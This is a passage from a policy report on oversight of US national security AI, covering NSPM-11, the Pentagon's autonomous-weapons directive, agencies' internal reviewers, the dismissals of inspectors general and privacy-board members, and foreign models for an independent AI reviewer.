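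The governance policy matters most for the border tool. OMB must write it with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose structure is set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. They must make it as consistent as possible with the civilian rules in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Since M-25-21 kept testing and impact assessments, a policy that followed it would restore much of the Framework and end the gap that has existed since June. But "to the extent appropriate" also allows a much less demanding policy. The policy must also include reporting requirements, but the White House did not specify who should receive the reports.

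Secrecy will limit what outsiders can learn from the other documents. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, the contents of the annex are not public. White House officials attached a classified annex to NSM-25 too, but in 2024 they also published detailed rules. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence must send the testing methods to two White House officials for review, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate". A separate strategy on AI risk management, also due in October, mainly concerns the security and availability of systems, so it is unlikely to replace the Framework's checks on bias or civil liberties.

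The delay matters more because agencies are not waiting for the rules before deploying AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is older than any of these rules. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the current edition is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It is meant to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less damaging. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development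 and again before fielding, though the Pentagon can waive this review in urgent cases.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the current edition showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but considered it an inadequate response to their ethical and legal dangers. By March 2026 it was more pessimistic. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it said meaningful safeguards were unlikely to last, citing the Pentagon's rejection of limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That dispute followed a 9 January order in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. The order is stronger evidence of what the department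 wants from its suppliers than of what the revised directive will contain, because the Pentagon could refuse a vendor's limits and still keep its own.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June, warning that a rapid rewrite of the directive could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). There is also some reason to worry about less visible changes. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) includes a provision on notification of waivers under the directive. If the Pentagon drops a requirement from the directive, it no longer needs to waive it, so there is no waiver to report to Congress.

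The directive needs some revision, mainly because targeting software now does part of what people used to expect of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, makes a more modest case for tightening the existing definitions. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would help with the gap the Framework left around strikes abroad. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which seems reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, although annual reviews give officials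 more chances to loosen it.

### The administration's case and its critics

The White House said it was replacing NSM-25 because the memorandum was outdated, burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors. It gave no example of a useful system that the Framework had delayed, so the burden is hard to judge. The complaint is still plausible, because a dozen minimum practices take time and analysts may need a new model before the paperwork is ready. The Framework allowed waivers for such cases, but only the agencies could show whether they were granted quickly enough.

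The second reason is democratic authority. The administration argues that accountability runs from voters to the president and down to the warfighter, and that the people in that chain should answer for how AI is used. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, largely agreed with the principle. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he found more continuity than change and wrote that experts from both parties had long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI. He questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy.

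Horowitz is right about the principles, but the procedures changed a great deal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the Framework's prohibited uses, high-impact category or minimum practices. The text does lack them, although the governance policy might supply them later. EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because US privacy and constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. The wording cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights, and NSPM-11 separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. The wording could still affect which harms an agency looks for, particularly at a border, where many of the people software flags are foreigners.

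Rocco was more favourable in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcoming the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical staff. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also saw a turn towards caution, partly because the memorandum demanded rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal (2026) read the same memorandum as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. These two readings can be reconciled, because Klare was comparing NSPM-11 with Trump's 2025 orders, which had concentrated on removing barriers. NSPM-11 is a step back from the 2024 Framework, which required realistic tests and also specified what agencies had to do with the results.

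Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was also fairly positive, and described NSPM-11 as an attempt to build the means to trust technology the government does not own. He counted independent evaluation among those means, though the memorandum never mentions it, and wanted Congress to fund it. He also thought the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance, and wanted Congress to write that limit into law.

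## How well do agencies check themselves?

NSPM-11 leaves most oversight of national security AI to the agencies that use it. The arguments for this are serious, but they assume that internal reviewers understand the systems and that somebody listens to the reviewers.

### The case for insiders

An internal reviewer at the NSA is already cleared to examine raw intercepts. She knows which sources the analysts distrust and how last month's software update changed the rankings. An outsider may wait months for the same access, and will then depend on the staff under review to interpret the material.

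Insiders can also act sooner. Suppose an update makes a translation tool misread one dialect of Arabic. A compliance officer in the agency can check the logs the same day and ask the programme manager to turn the tool off. An inspector who visits once a year may find the mistake only after analysts have relied on it for months. The advantage is even larger before a system goes into service, when outsiders may not know that it exists.

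The law also holds insiders responsible. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can face a court martial, and an agency head answers to the president and Congress. A member of an outside board who blocks a useful tool, or approves a bad one, risks much less. Nguyen and Horowitz both accept this argument, and Nguyen wrote that NSPM-11 anchors accountability "where authority already lives". He expects agencies to test a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs and cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. An outside board could recommend cutting off a system, but only the people running it can do so within minutes.

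The Pentagon also argues that good internal checks make AI spread faster. Its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems, held that people hesitate to use software they don't trust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the plan in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On this view, reviewers and commanders both want a tool that works.

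Horowitz attached a condition to his support. Human accountability works, he wrote, only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

### Surveillance and watchlists

Surveillance has the longest record of agencies policing themselves, and some of the best and worst examples come from the NSA. In 2016 its inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts had been searching one store of intercepted internet traffic for Americans' identifiers, such as email addresses, although the rules had forbidden this since 2011. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the violations, because the evidence was in the agency's own search logs.

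The NSA's own staff found the violations, but the findings had consequences only after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court became involved. The NSA told the court about the violations in October 2016, a few weeks after a hearing at which it had not mentioned the internal reviews. The court blamed that omission on an institutional "lack of candor", as its April 2017 opinion records. It delayed its yearly approval of the programme, and the NSA eventually stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target.

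An earlier case gives reason to doubt that insiders will understand complicated software. The court allowed the NSA to search its store of Americans' phone records only for numbers with a reasonable suspected link to terrorism. From 2006, an automated process also compared incoming records with an alert list. By January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard, according to a March 2009 order by Judge Reggie Walton. Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem after an NSA briefing. The NSA explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system, although matching numbers against a list is much easier to follow than machine learning.

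Leaders sometimes keep internal overseers out altogether. Five inspectors general reported jointly in 2009 on the warrantless surveillance programme that President Bush began in October 2001. The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of it for most of its first year. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of it as lawful, so the White House counsel signed the authorisation instead. Bush changed the programme only after senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. Few privacy officers could influence a president by threatening to resign.

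The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without the approved privacy assessments that the law required. The department's privacy office had not enforced its own rules.

Quality checks have also missed errors in watchlists. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 105 records that the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center had already reviewed, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent of them. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student, on the No Fly List because he filled in a form the wrong way round. He learned of his mistake in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

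These examples are a skewed sample. When a compliance officer gets a tool fixed internally, the fix produces no court opinion, so the public record probably understates how often internal checks succeed. The record also omits violations that nobody noticed.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The GAO's October 2026 report is the most detailed recent account of an agency trying to govern its own AI. A Senate committee asked for it in a report on the 2025 defence authorisation bill. Starting in September 2024, the auditors spoke to officials and surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the five armed services, two combatant commands and three agencies. Each answered questions about a single use of AI, such as automatic target recognition.

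The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that the total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The GAO acknowledged that the ten uses it reviewed cannot represent all of them. Pentagon components answered the GAO's questions between June and August 2025, so some results may also be out of date.

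| Survey question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps in guidance to establish oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
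| Do any requirements for the system match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |

The first two rows, which look encouraging, describe only what components have written into guidance. A body that exists in guidance can still be inactive. The Pentagon's own Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for such problems since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

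Four components told the GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. While building their own governance structure, for instance, Air Force officials struggled to learn what other components were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

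The Responsible AI Division, the office behind the council, is very small. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central AI office. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That made one person for every 126 known AI uses. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, since the components do most of the work and the division mostly guides them. But the guidance was also behind schedule. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

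Some answers also weaken the argument that insiders have better access. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models, so even officials with full security clearances can still know little about a model that a company built.

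The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email, but the auditors did not report any reasons or plan. Officials had already told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation of the AI office. Both recommendations remained open in late October, with no completion date.

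The Pentagon's record on similar advice is poor. GAO had earlier asked it to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, but according to Bot Mutiny, GAO's AI workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

Homeland Security has had similar problems. The GAO checked one of the department's cybersecurity tools against 11 practices for accountable AI and found that it had fully followed four, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. Staff had not documented the source of the data used to detect personal information or assessed whether it was reliable. If a border agency skipped the same two steps for a passenger-scoring tool, it could not discover that the tool had learned from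 a faulty watchlist.

### The inspectors general

Inspectors general have the most formal independence of any internal reviewers. President Trump dismissed at least 17 of them on 24 January 2025, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The heads of the agencies they audited then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

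A president may remove an inspector general but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general, including Storch, sued in February 2025 for reinstatement and back pay. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law (The Washington Times, 2025).

The judge nevertheless refused to reinstate the inspectors general. An injunction requires irreparable harm, and losing 30 days of work did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

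Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress could not bar the president from removing the commission's members without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated the power to remove such officials as part of the president's executive power.

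The decision did not directly settle the position of inspectors general. Their statute requires notice and an explanation, which restricts a president much less than a list of permitted grounds, so it may survive. But even if Storch and the others won completely, a president could still dismiss their successors with a month's notice. In July 2026 their case was heading towards summary judgment, and they might receive money but were unlikely to get their old jobs back.

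The dismissals did not abolish the offices, and Platte Moring has since taken Storch's post. Career auditors can still investigate AI. Shortly before Storch's removal, they finished DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which examined how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI. The office had already carried out one of the evaluation's two recommendations and had agreed to act on the other.

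Nobody can easily measure whether the next inspector general will be more cautious. Inspectors general had reason to be cautious even before 2025. In 2020 Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, who had alerted Congress to a whistleblower's complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine.

### Cuts to civil-liberties and civilian-harm offices

Other internal reviewers have lost staff or standing since 2025. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss nearly everyone in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints and advises on programmes such as watchlisting and traveller screening. The department said that this office and two others obstructed immigration enforcement. Officials could shrink the civil rights office but not lawfully abolish it, because statute requires it to exist.

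The Pentagon had meanwhile made preventing civilian harm a lower priority. It adopted a plan to reduce such harm in 2022, and in 2023 it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to gather expertise on how military operations harm civilians and how to prevent it. In March 2025 journalists reported that the department intended to close the centre. One of its former staff members warned in Just Security's 2026 article *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* that the work could be dismantled as it lost priority.

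Targeting software needs information about civilians as well as enemies. A no-strike list is useful only if somebody keeps its entries for schools, hospitals and power stations up to date. A former staff member found no Pentagon programme to develop AI for preventing civilian harm, in a year when the department planned to spend more than $13 billion on AI.

On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school and reportedly killed more than 100 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Checking for outdated information about civilian sites is close to the centre's purpose, though a better-staffed centre might not have prevented the strike. The Pentagon had not released its own findings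 by late November, so outsiders cannot tell which internal check failed.

### What money can fix

Lack of staff is the easiest of these weaknesses to see, and money helps. Seven more people in the Responsible AI Division could finish overdue guidance and help components that don't know whether anyone will monitor their systems. But the Pentagon had already authorised those seven posts. Defense Secretary Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, except where he approved an exemption, and the department eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions that year, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Hegseth also cut the operational test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, as Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported. Besides funding reviewers, Congress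 has to make sure the department hires them.

Adding staff does not fix a lack of authority. Even if Homeland Security's privacy office had had twice the staff in 2023, other officials could still have bought location data without its approval. The office needed the power to block the purchase and the will to use it. An office's rank also matters. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters expected the move to connect research more closely with use in the field. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the office's predecessor, thought it signaled to the forces that AI was not a priority.

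An office with less access to the secretary will find it harder to stop a service from fielding a system, though neither side was mainly arguing about oversight. The secretary could reverse the move with a memo. Congress could also require by law that the office report directly to the secretary, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon technology office.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove when an agency checks itself. According to GAO, the Responsible AI Division was supposed to assess systems rigorously while also accelerating adoption and streamlining regulatory barriers. Rigorous testing can help adoption by persuading commanders to use a good tool, but the two aims conflict when a system tests badly. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth added that Responsible AI meant using models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.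 The department's leader can therefore change the definition of responsibility that its officials use when they check its AI.

Under the 2024 Framework, a chief AI officer could grant a border tool a waiver and then evaluate it. More staff would have given that officer better evidence but no stronger reason to report bad news, and more authority might have made the conflict of interest worse. A separate test office in the same department would still answer to the same secretary. Only a reviewer whose job and budget are outside the secretary's control can remove the pressure against reporting bad news.

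An independent reviewer would still need capable staff inside the agency. The surveillance court could confront the NSA in 2016 because the agency's compliance staff had already reviewed the search logs. Without their review, the judges would have had only the government's assurance that analysts were following the rules.

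## What would an independent reviewer look like?

In April 2024, three months before the coalition's letter, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU published in Just Security the most detailed American design for an outside reviewer of national security AI. They modeled it on the privacy board and wanted Congress either to enlarge that board or to create a similar one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed most of the board's members, and any assessment of the design now has to take those dismissals into account.

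### Patel and Toomey's design

The reviewer would cover all AI used in national security systems. Patel and Toomey pointed out that the privacy board's counterterrorism remit could exclude software used against racial-justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or in counterintelligence programmes aimed at Chinese Americans. They also wanted an explicit duty to protect civil rights, because the board's public reports had not focused on how programmes affect racial groups and minorities.

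This remit is meant to cover what M-24-10 left out, but it has two gaps. The reviewer could not review the intelligence agencies' ordinary systems, which M-24-10 also exempted. An agency could also avoid review of a borderline tool by deciding that it was not a national security system. Congress could close both gaps by extending the remit to every system the intelligence agencies run and letting the reviewer decide whether a borderline tool is a national security system.

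The reviewer would follow a system from the first decision to deploy it through later changes to its software or conditions of use, and would read the agency's own impact assessments and audits. If the need for a system did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, the reviewer could recommend that the agency stop using it. M-24-10 had a similar test, but left each agency to apply it to its own systems.

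All members would work full time, and the qualifications would include expertise in machine learning. A committee of outside engineers could advise them. At the privacy board, only the chair works full time, while the others receive a daily fee for a limited number of days each year. Patel and Toomey thought this might partly explain why most members had left after about three years and only one had ever served a full six.

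They wanted Congress to state explicitly that the reviewer could see training data, testing procedures and the models themselves, as it had considered doing for the privacy board in 2021. Companies own much of that material. The board can subpoena outsiders only through the attorney general, and the design appears to keep that arrangement, so the reviewer would need help from a member of the president's cabinet whenever a vendor refused. The board had never reported trouble getting information, though its best-known reviews did not require examining the inner workings of a commercial model.

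A reviewer with access still needs to know what to ask for, so each agency head would name a senior official to tell the reviewer about every existing or proposed system. The reviewer would also have to seek declassification of its own reports and challenge secrecy it considered excessive.

With these powers, the reviewer would have heard about the hypothetical border tool while the agency was still planning it. It could have demanded the full trial results, including the disparity that the chief AI officer could leave out of a waiver. It could then have recommended a delay, but the agency could have launched the tool anyway.

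### What the privacy board achieved

The board began in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President. White House officials made about 200 changes to its first report, and a member resigned, calling for the board to become independent. Congress moved it out of the White House a few months later, Greg Nojeim of CDT told Hendrix (2025) in *Watching the Watchers*. The board did not have a quorum again for almost five years.

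The board's most influential work followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The NSA's store of phone records, which it had searched with the alert list, held the numbers, times and durations of most Americans' calls, but not what anyone said. The board explained the programme and the legal theory behind it in plain language. According to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025), the government had read Section 215 of the Patriot Act in a way that nobody would have guessed from the text, and the surveillance court had secretly accepted that reading. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the statute did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court rejected the government's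 reading in May 2015, and Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 the same year.

How much the board contributed to this is hard to tell, since Snowden, the judges and a public outcry were all pushing for the same outcome. Its most valuable contribution was probably its finding about the programme's usefulness, because officials had defended the programme by citing secret successes that only someone with access to the files could check. But a leak, rather than the board, started the public debate, which is a good argument for requiring agencies to notify a reviewer of their systems.

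The board's 2023 report on Section 702 had more mixed results. Under that law, agencies collected foreigners' communications without a warrant, and the FBI could search the collection for information about Americans. The board published about 300 pages on how the program worked and where it had gone wrong. Its three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches for Americans, while its two Republicans refused to sign and wrote their own analysis. Congress renewed the law in 2024 with limited reforms and no warrant requirement. Beth Williams, one of the two Republicans, said in *Keynote with Beth Williams* (2025) that Congress adopted many of their recommendations.

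FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board deserves only part of the credit for the drop, because the FBI had started tightening its rules before the board published its report.

Two other reviews were less successful. Critics called the board's report on Executive Order 12333 weak. The order, issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection abroad that takes place without a court's involvement. The board also reviewed XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic, and critics, including one of the board's own members, criticised the board for not seeking to declassify the result. That review is perhaps the closest precedent for reviewing AI, because XKeyscore is analytic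 software rather than a legal power, but the public learned little from it.

The board was very small for its task. In 2023 its 25 staff watched a counterterrorism effort that had cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018. Between its creation in 2007 and April 2024, the board issued eight public reports on programmes and four follow-ups. Even at the faster pace of one review a year, it would need 378 years to cover the AI uses that the Pentagon alone had counted by February 2026. More money would help, but no plausible budget would let a reviewer examine every system. The reviewer would have to choose a few high-risk systems each year and rely on the agencies' own tests for most of the others.

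### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed Democratic members of the board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their positions. Trump removed all three Democrats, which left Williams as the only member, two short of a quorum. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued in February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

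Their case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had written the 2009 order about the NSA's alert list. The board's statute has no rule on dismissing members, but Walton ruled in May that Congress had implied one by making the board independent. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. He ordered the government to reinstate both men.

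An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges wrote that Congress must use clear language to restrict a president's power to dismiss officials. They added that courts had inferred a restriction only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the privacy board only analyses and advises. Nojeim reasonably countered that the original statute had members serve at the president's pleasure, and that Congress deleted those words and wrote that the board "shall be independent". The deletion is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but it is not the explicit rule the judges demanded.

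In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). That decision came in June 2026, but no final ruling in the privacy board's case appears to have followed. A win for Felten and LeBlanc would no longer achieve much, because Felten's time on the board would have ended by January 2026 anyway. Only LeBlanc could return, and he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

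A president can also silence such a board by leaving seats empty. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the board had about eight staff and was heading for a single voting member, and that disagreements between the parties had also held up appointments under Presidents Bush and Obama. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's influence over regulators, since a regulator without enough members cannot act. Those rules would be a mistake for a watchdog, because a president who dislikes scrutiny benefits when the watchdog cannot act. Congress could instead let the reviewer's staff open investigations themselves and let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors.

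### What one member can do

The board is still working, mainly because of a policy its members adopted in October 2024, before they lost their quorum. Williams can approve staff reports on projects that the board had already opened. She can also request documents, question officials, brief Congress and publish under her own name, but she cannot formally open new projects. The staff could therefore continue their study of facial recognition at airports, but not begin an official board review of a surveillance tool that an agency introduced in 2026.

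Some of PCLOB's recent work criticises the government. According to its *Events and Press*, the staff found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources.

The staff's April 2026 report on Section 702 was much more controversial. It concluded that the programme was valuable, that recent reforms had improved compliance, and that the drop in FBI searches for Americans might cause the bureau to miss threats. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) described it as a strong case for renewing the law. Jake Laperruque of CDT told Nextgov that it was "a BethCLOB report", not a real board report.

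The staff may be right about the searches, since an agent who fears breaking a complicated rule might well skip one he ought to make. But in 2023 readers could compare the Democrats' and Republicans' arguments and see where people with the same secret files disagreed. In 2026 they had only one view, published with the approval of a single member whom the president could dismiss. Williams had sharply criticised the FBI in 2023, so her critics may be unfair to her personally, but people without clearances can't check whether they are.

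The repeal of Section 702 has since taken effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains. Officials can still compel American technology companies to help with surveillance until March 2027, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). Congress is therefore considering, without a report from a full board, whether to bring the law back.

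### Can Congress protect a reviewer from the president?

The administration's case for the chain of command rests partly on the constitutional argument that a reviewer inside the executive branch the president cannot dismiss weakens the link between voters and the officials who act for them. The appeals court relied on the same idea when it suspended Walton's order.

*Slaughter* strengthened the argument but did not settle it for a purely advisory body. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by regulating them, deciding cases or suing. The privacy board does none of these things, so Congress could explicitly protect its members from dismissal and have a respectable argument that the protection was constitutional. However, the justices declined to define the limits of executive power and overruled whatever remained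 of the 1935 precedent on which independent commissions had relied, so a cautious drafter would assume the protection might fail.

Patel and Toomey did not discuss protecting the reviewer's members from dismissal, which now looks like the biggest gap in their design. That protection would be harder to add if the reviewer also had stronger powers. A reviewer that issued its own subpoenas to AI companies would be acting against private parties, so sending the subpoenas through the attorney general may be legally safer, though this would weaken the reviewer. A veto over weapons or intelligence systems would be riskier still, because it would limit the president's command of the armed forces. An American reviewer inside the executive branch probably cannot have both members who are protected from dismissal and the power to stop a system.

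### Reviewers in other democracies

The Netherlands has given outside reviewers more power than Patel and Toomey proposed. Since 2018 a three-member commission, known by its Dutch initials TIB, has checked whether a minister acted lawfully in approving intrusive operations such as hacking and bulk interception. At least two of its members must have experience as judges. If the commission finds the approval unlawful, the intelligence services may not carry out the operation.

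A separate Dutch committee, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do during and after an operation, and it can look directly into their systems. In a 2022 report on automated tools for searching open sources, it found that the services could use them to search enormous amounts of personal data, including leaked data, under a legal power too general for the purpose. The same year, its complaints branch ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained.

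The services complained that prior approval was too slow for operations against foreign hackers, who can change servers within hours. In 2024 a temporary law moved some of the checks from the TIB to the CTIVD, which could examine these operations while they were running and order the services to stop. The law also let the government appeal to a court. A similar compromise seems sensible for AI, because a system can change a lot after its first approval.

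Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who leads a group of current and former judges. A minister must sign a warrant for interception or hacking, and in most cases one of the judges must then approve it. The commissioner's inspectors also check how agencies handle the data afterwards. In 2019 the commissioner described MI5's handling of some intercepted material as "undoubtedly unlawful". MI5 had reported the problem itself, but late. It had a strong reason to fix the problem because the judges could refuse its next warrants.

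Warrants control what an agency may collect or examine more than which software it uses. A judge can approve an interception without checking how often the translation program gets a dialect wrong. In 2024, Britain relaxed its rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted such data to train machine-learning tools. The judges approve categories of these datasets, and the agencies can then add individual datasets themselves.

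Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is closest to the American design. It can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department, but its recommendations are not binding. In 2022 it published a review of how the border agency used airline data to select passengers for extra scrutiny. NSIRA found that the agency could not always justify the characteristics it used, which created a risk of discrimination. It also found that the agency had not recorded its decisions well enough for anyone to verify them. An American reviewer could ask the same questions about the invented border tool.

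These bodies are much better precedents for overseeing surveillance and border software than for overseeing weapons. They mostly supervise intelligence work, and none routinely approves the software an army uses to select targets.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and dismisses? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who may publish? | Who can stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board | The president appoints with Senate consent, and dismissed three members in 2025 | Congress | Law gives it classified files and interviews | The board, but agencies control secrets | The agency; the board only advises |
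| Patel and Toomey's design | As for the privacy board, with no stated protection | Congress, with a larger budget | Law would add training data, tests and models | As for the board, with a duty to seek declassification | The agency; the reviewer only advises |
| Dutch TIB | Parliament nominates from a shortlist; dismissal only on fixed grounds | The prime minister's ministry | Services must supply what it needs to judge a request | The TIB, in an annual report without secrets | The TIB can block an operation |
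| Dutch CTIVD | As for the TIB | The prime minister's ministry | It can enter the services' systems | Public reports with secret annexes | It can stop some operations and order deletion |
| UK commissioner | The prime minister appoints on senior judges' advice; dismissal normally needs both houses of Parliament | The Home Office | Law gives wide access and inspections | The prime minister can withhold parts of reports | The judges can refuse a warrant |
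| Canada's NSIRA | The government appoints after consulting party leaders | Parliament | Law gives it everything except cabinet secrets | NSIRA, after removing secrets | The agency; NSIRA only advises |

The British commissioner does poorly on two of the five tests. The Home Office, whose minister signs MI5's warrants, pays for the commissioner's staff, and the prime minister can remove material from the reports before they are published. Secure appointments and the power to refuse a warrant seem to make up for much of this. The American board was formally more independent in its funding and publishing, but it lost its quorum within days of a new president taking office.

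### Would another reviewer be worth the trouble?

National security agencies already have several overseers, and a new one would ask for many of the same documents. Engineers would spend time answering its questions when they could be fixing software. But most existing offices either work inside a single agency or examine spending or weapons rather than civil rights. The new reviewer could limit duplication by starting with the existing offices' reports.

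An independent reviewer should also question the people who ran the tests. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agency can easily produce a reassuring written summary, but that keeping up a false account under repeated questioning would be much harder for its technical staff. The paper acknowledges that nobody appears to have tested this idea directly in the oversight of secret programs. Questioning staff still seems a low-effort way to find out whether an evaluation was thorough.

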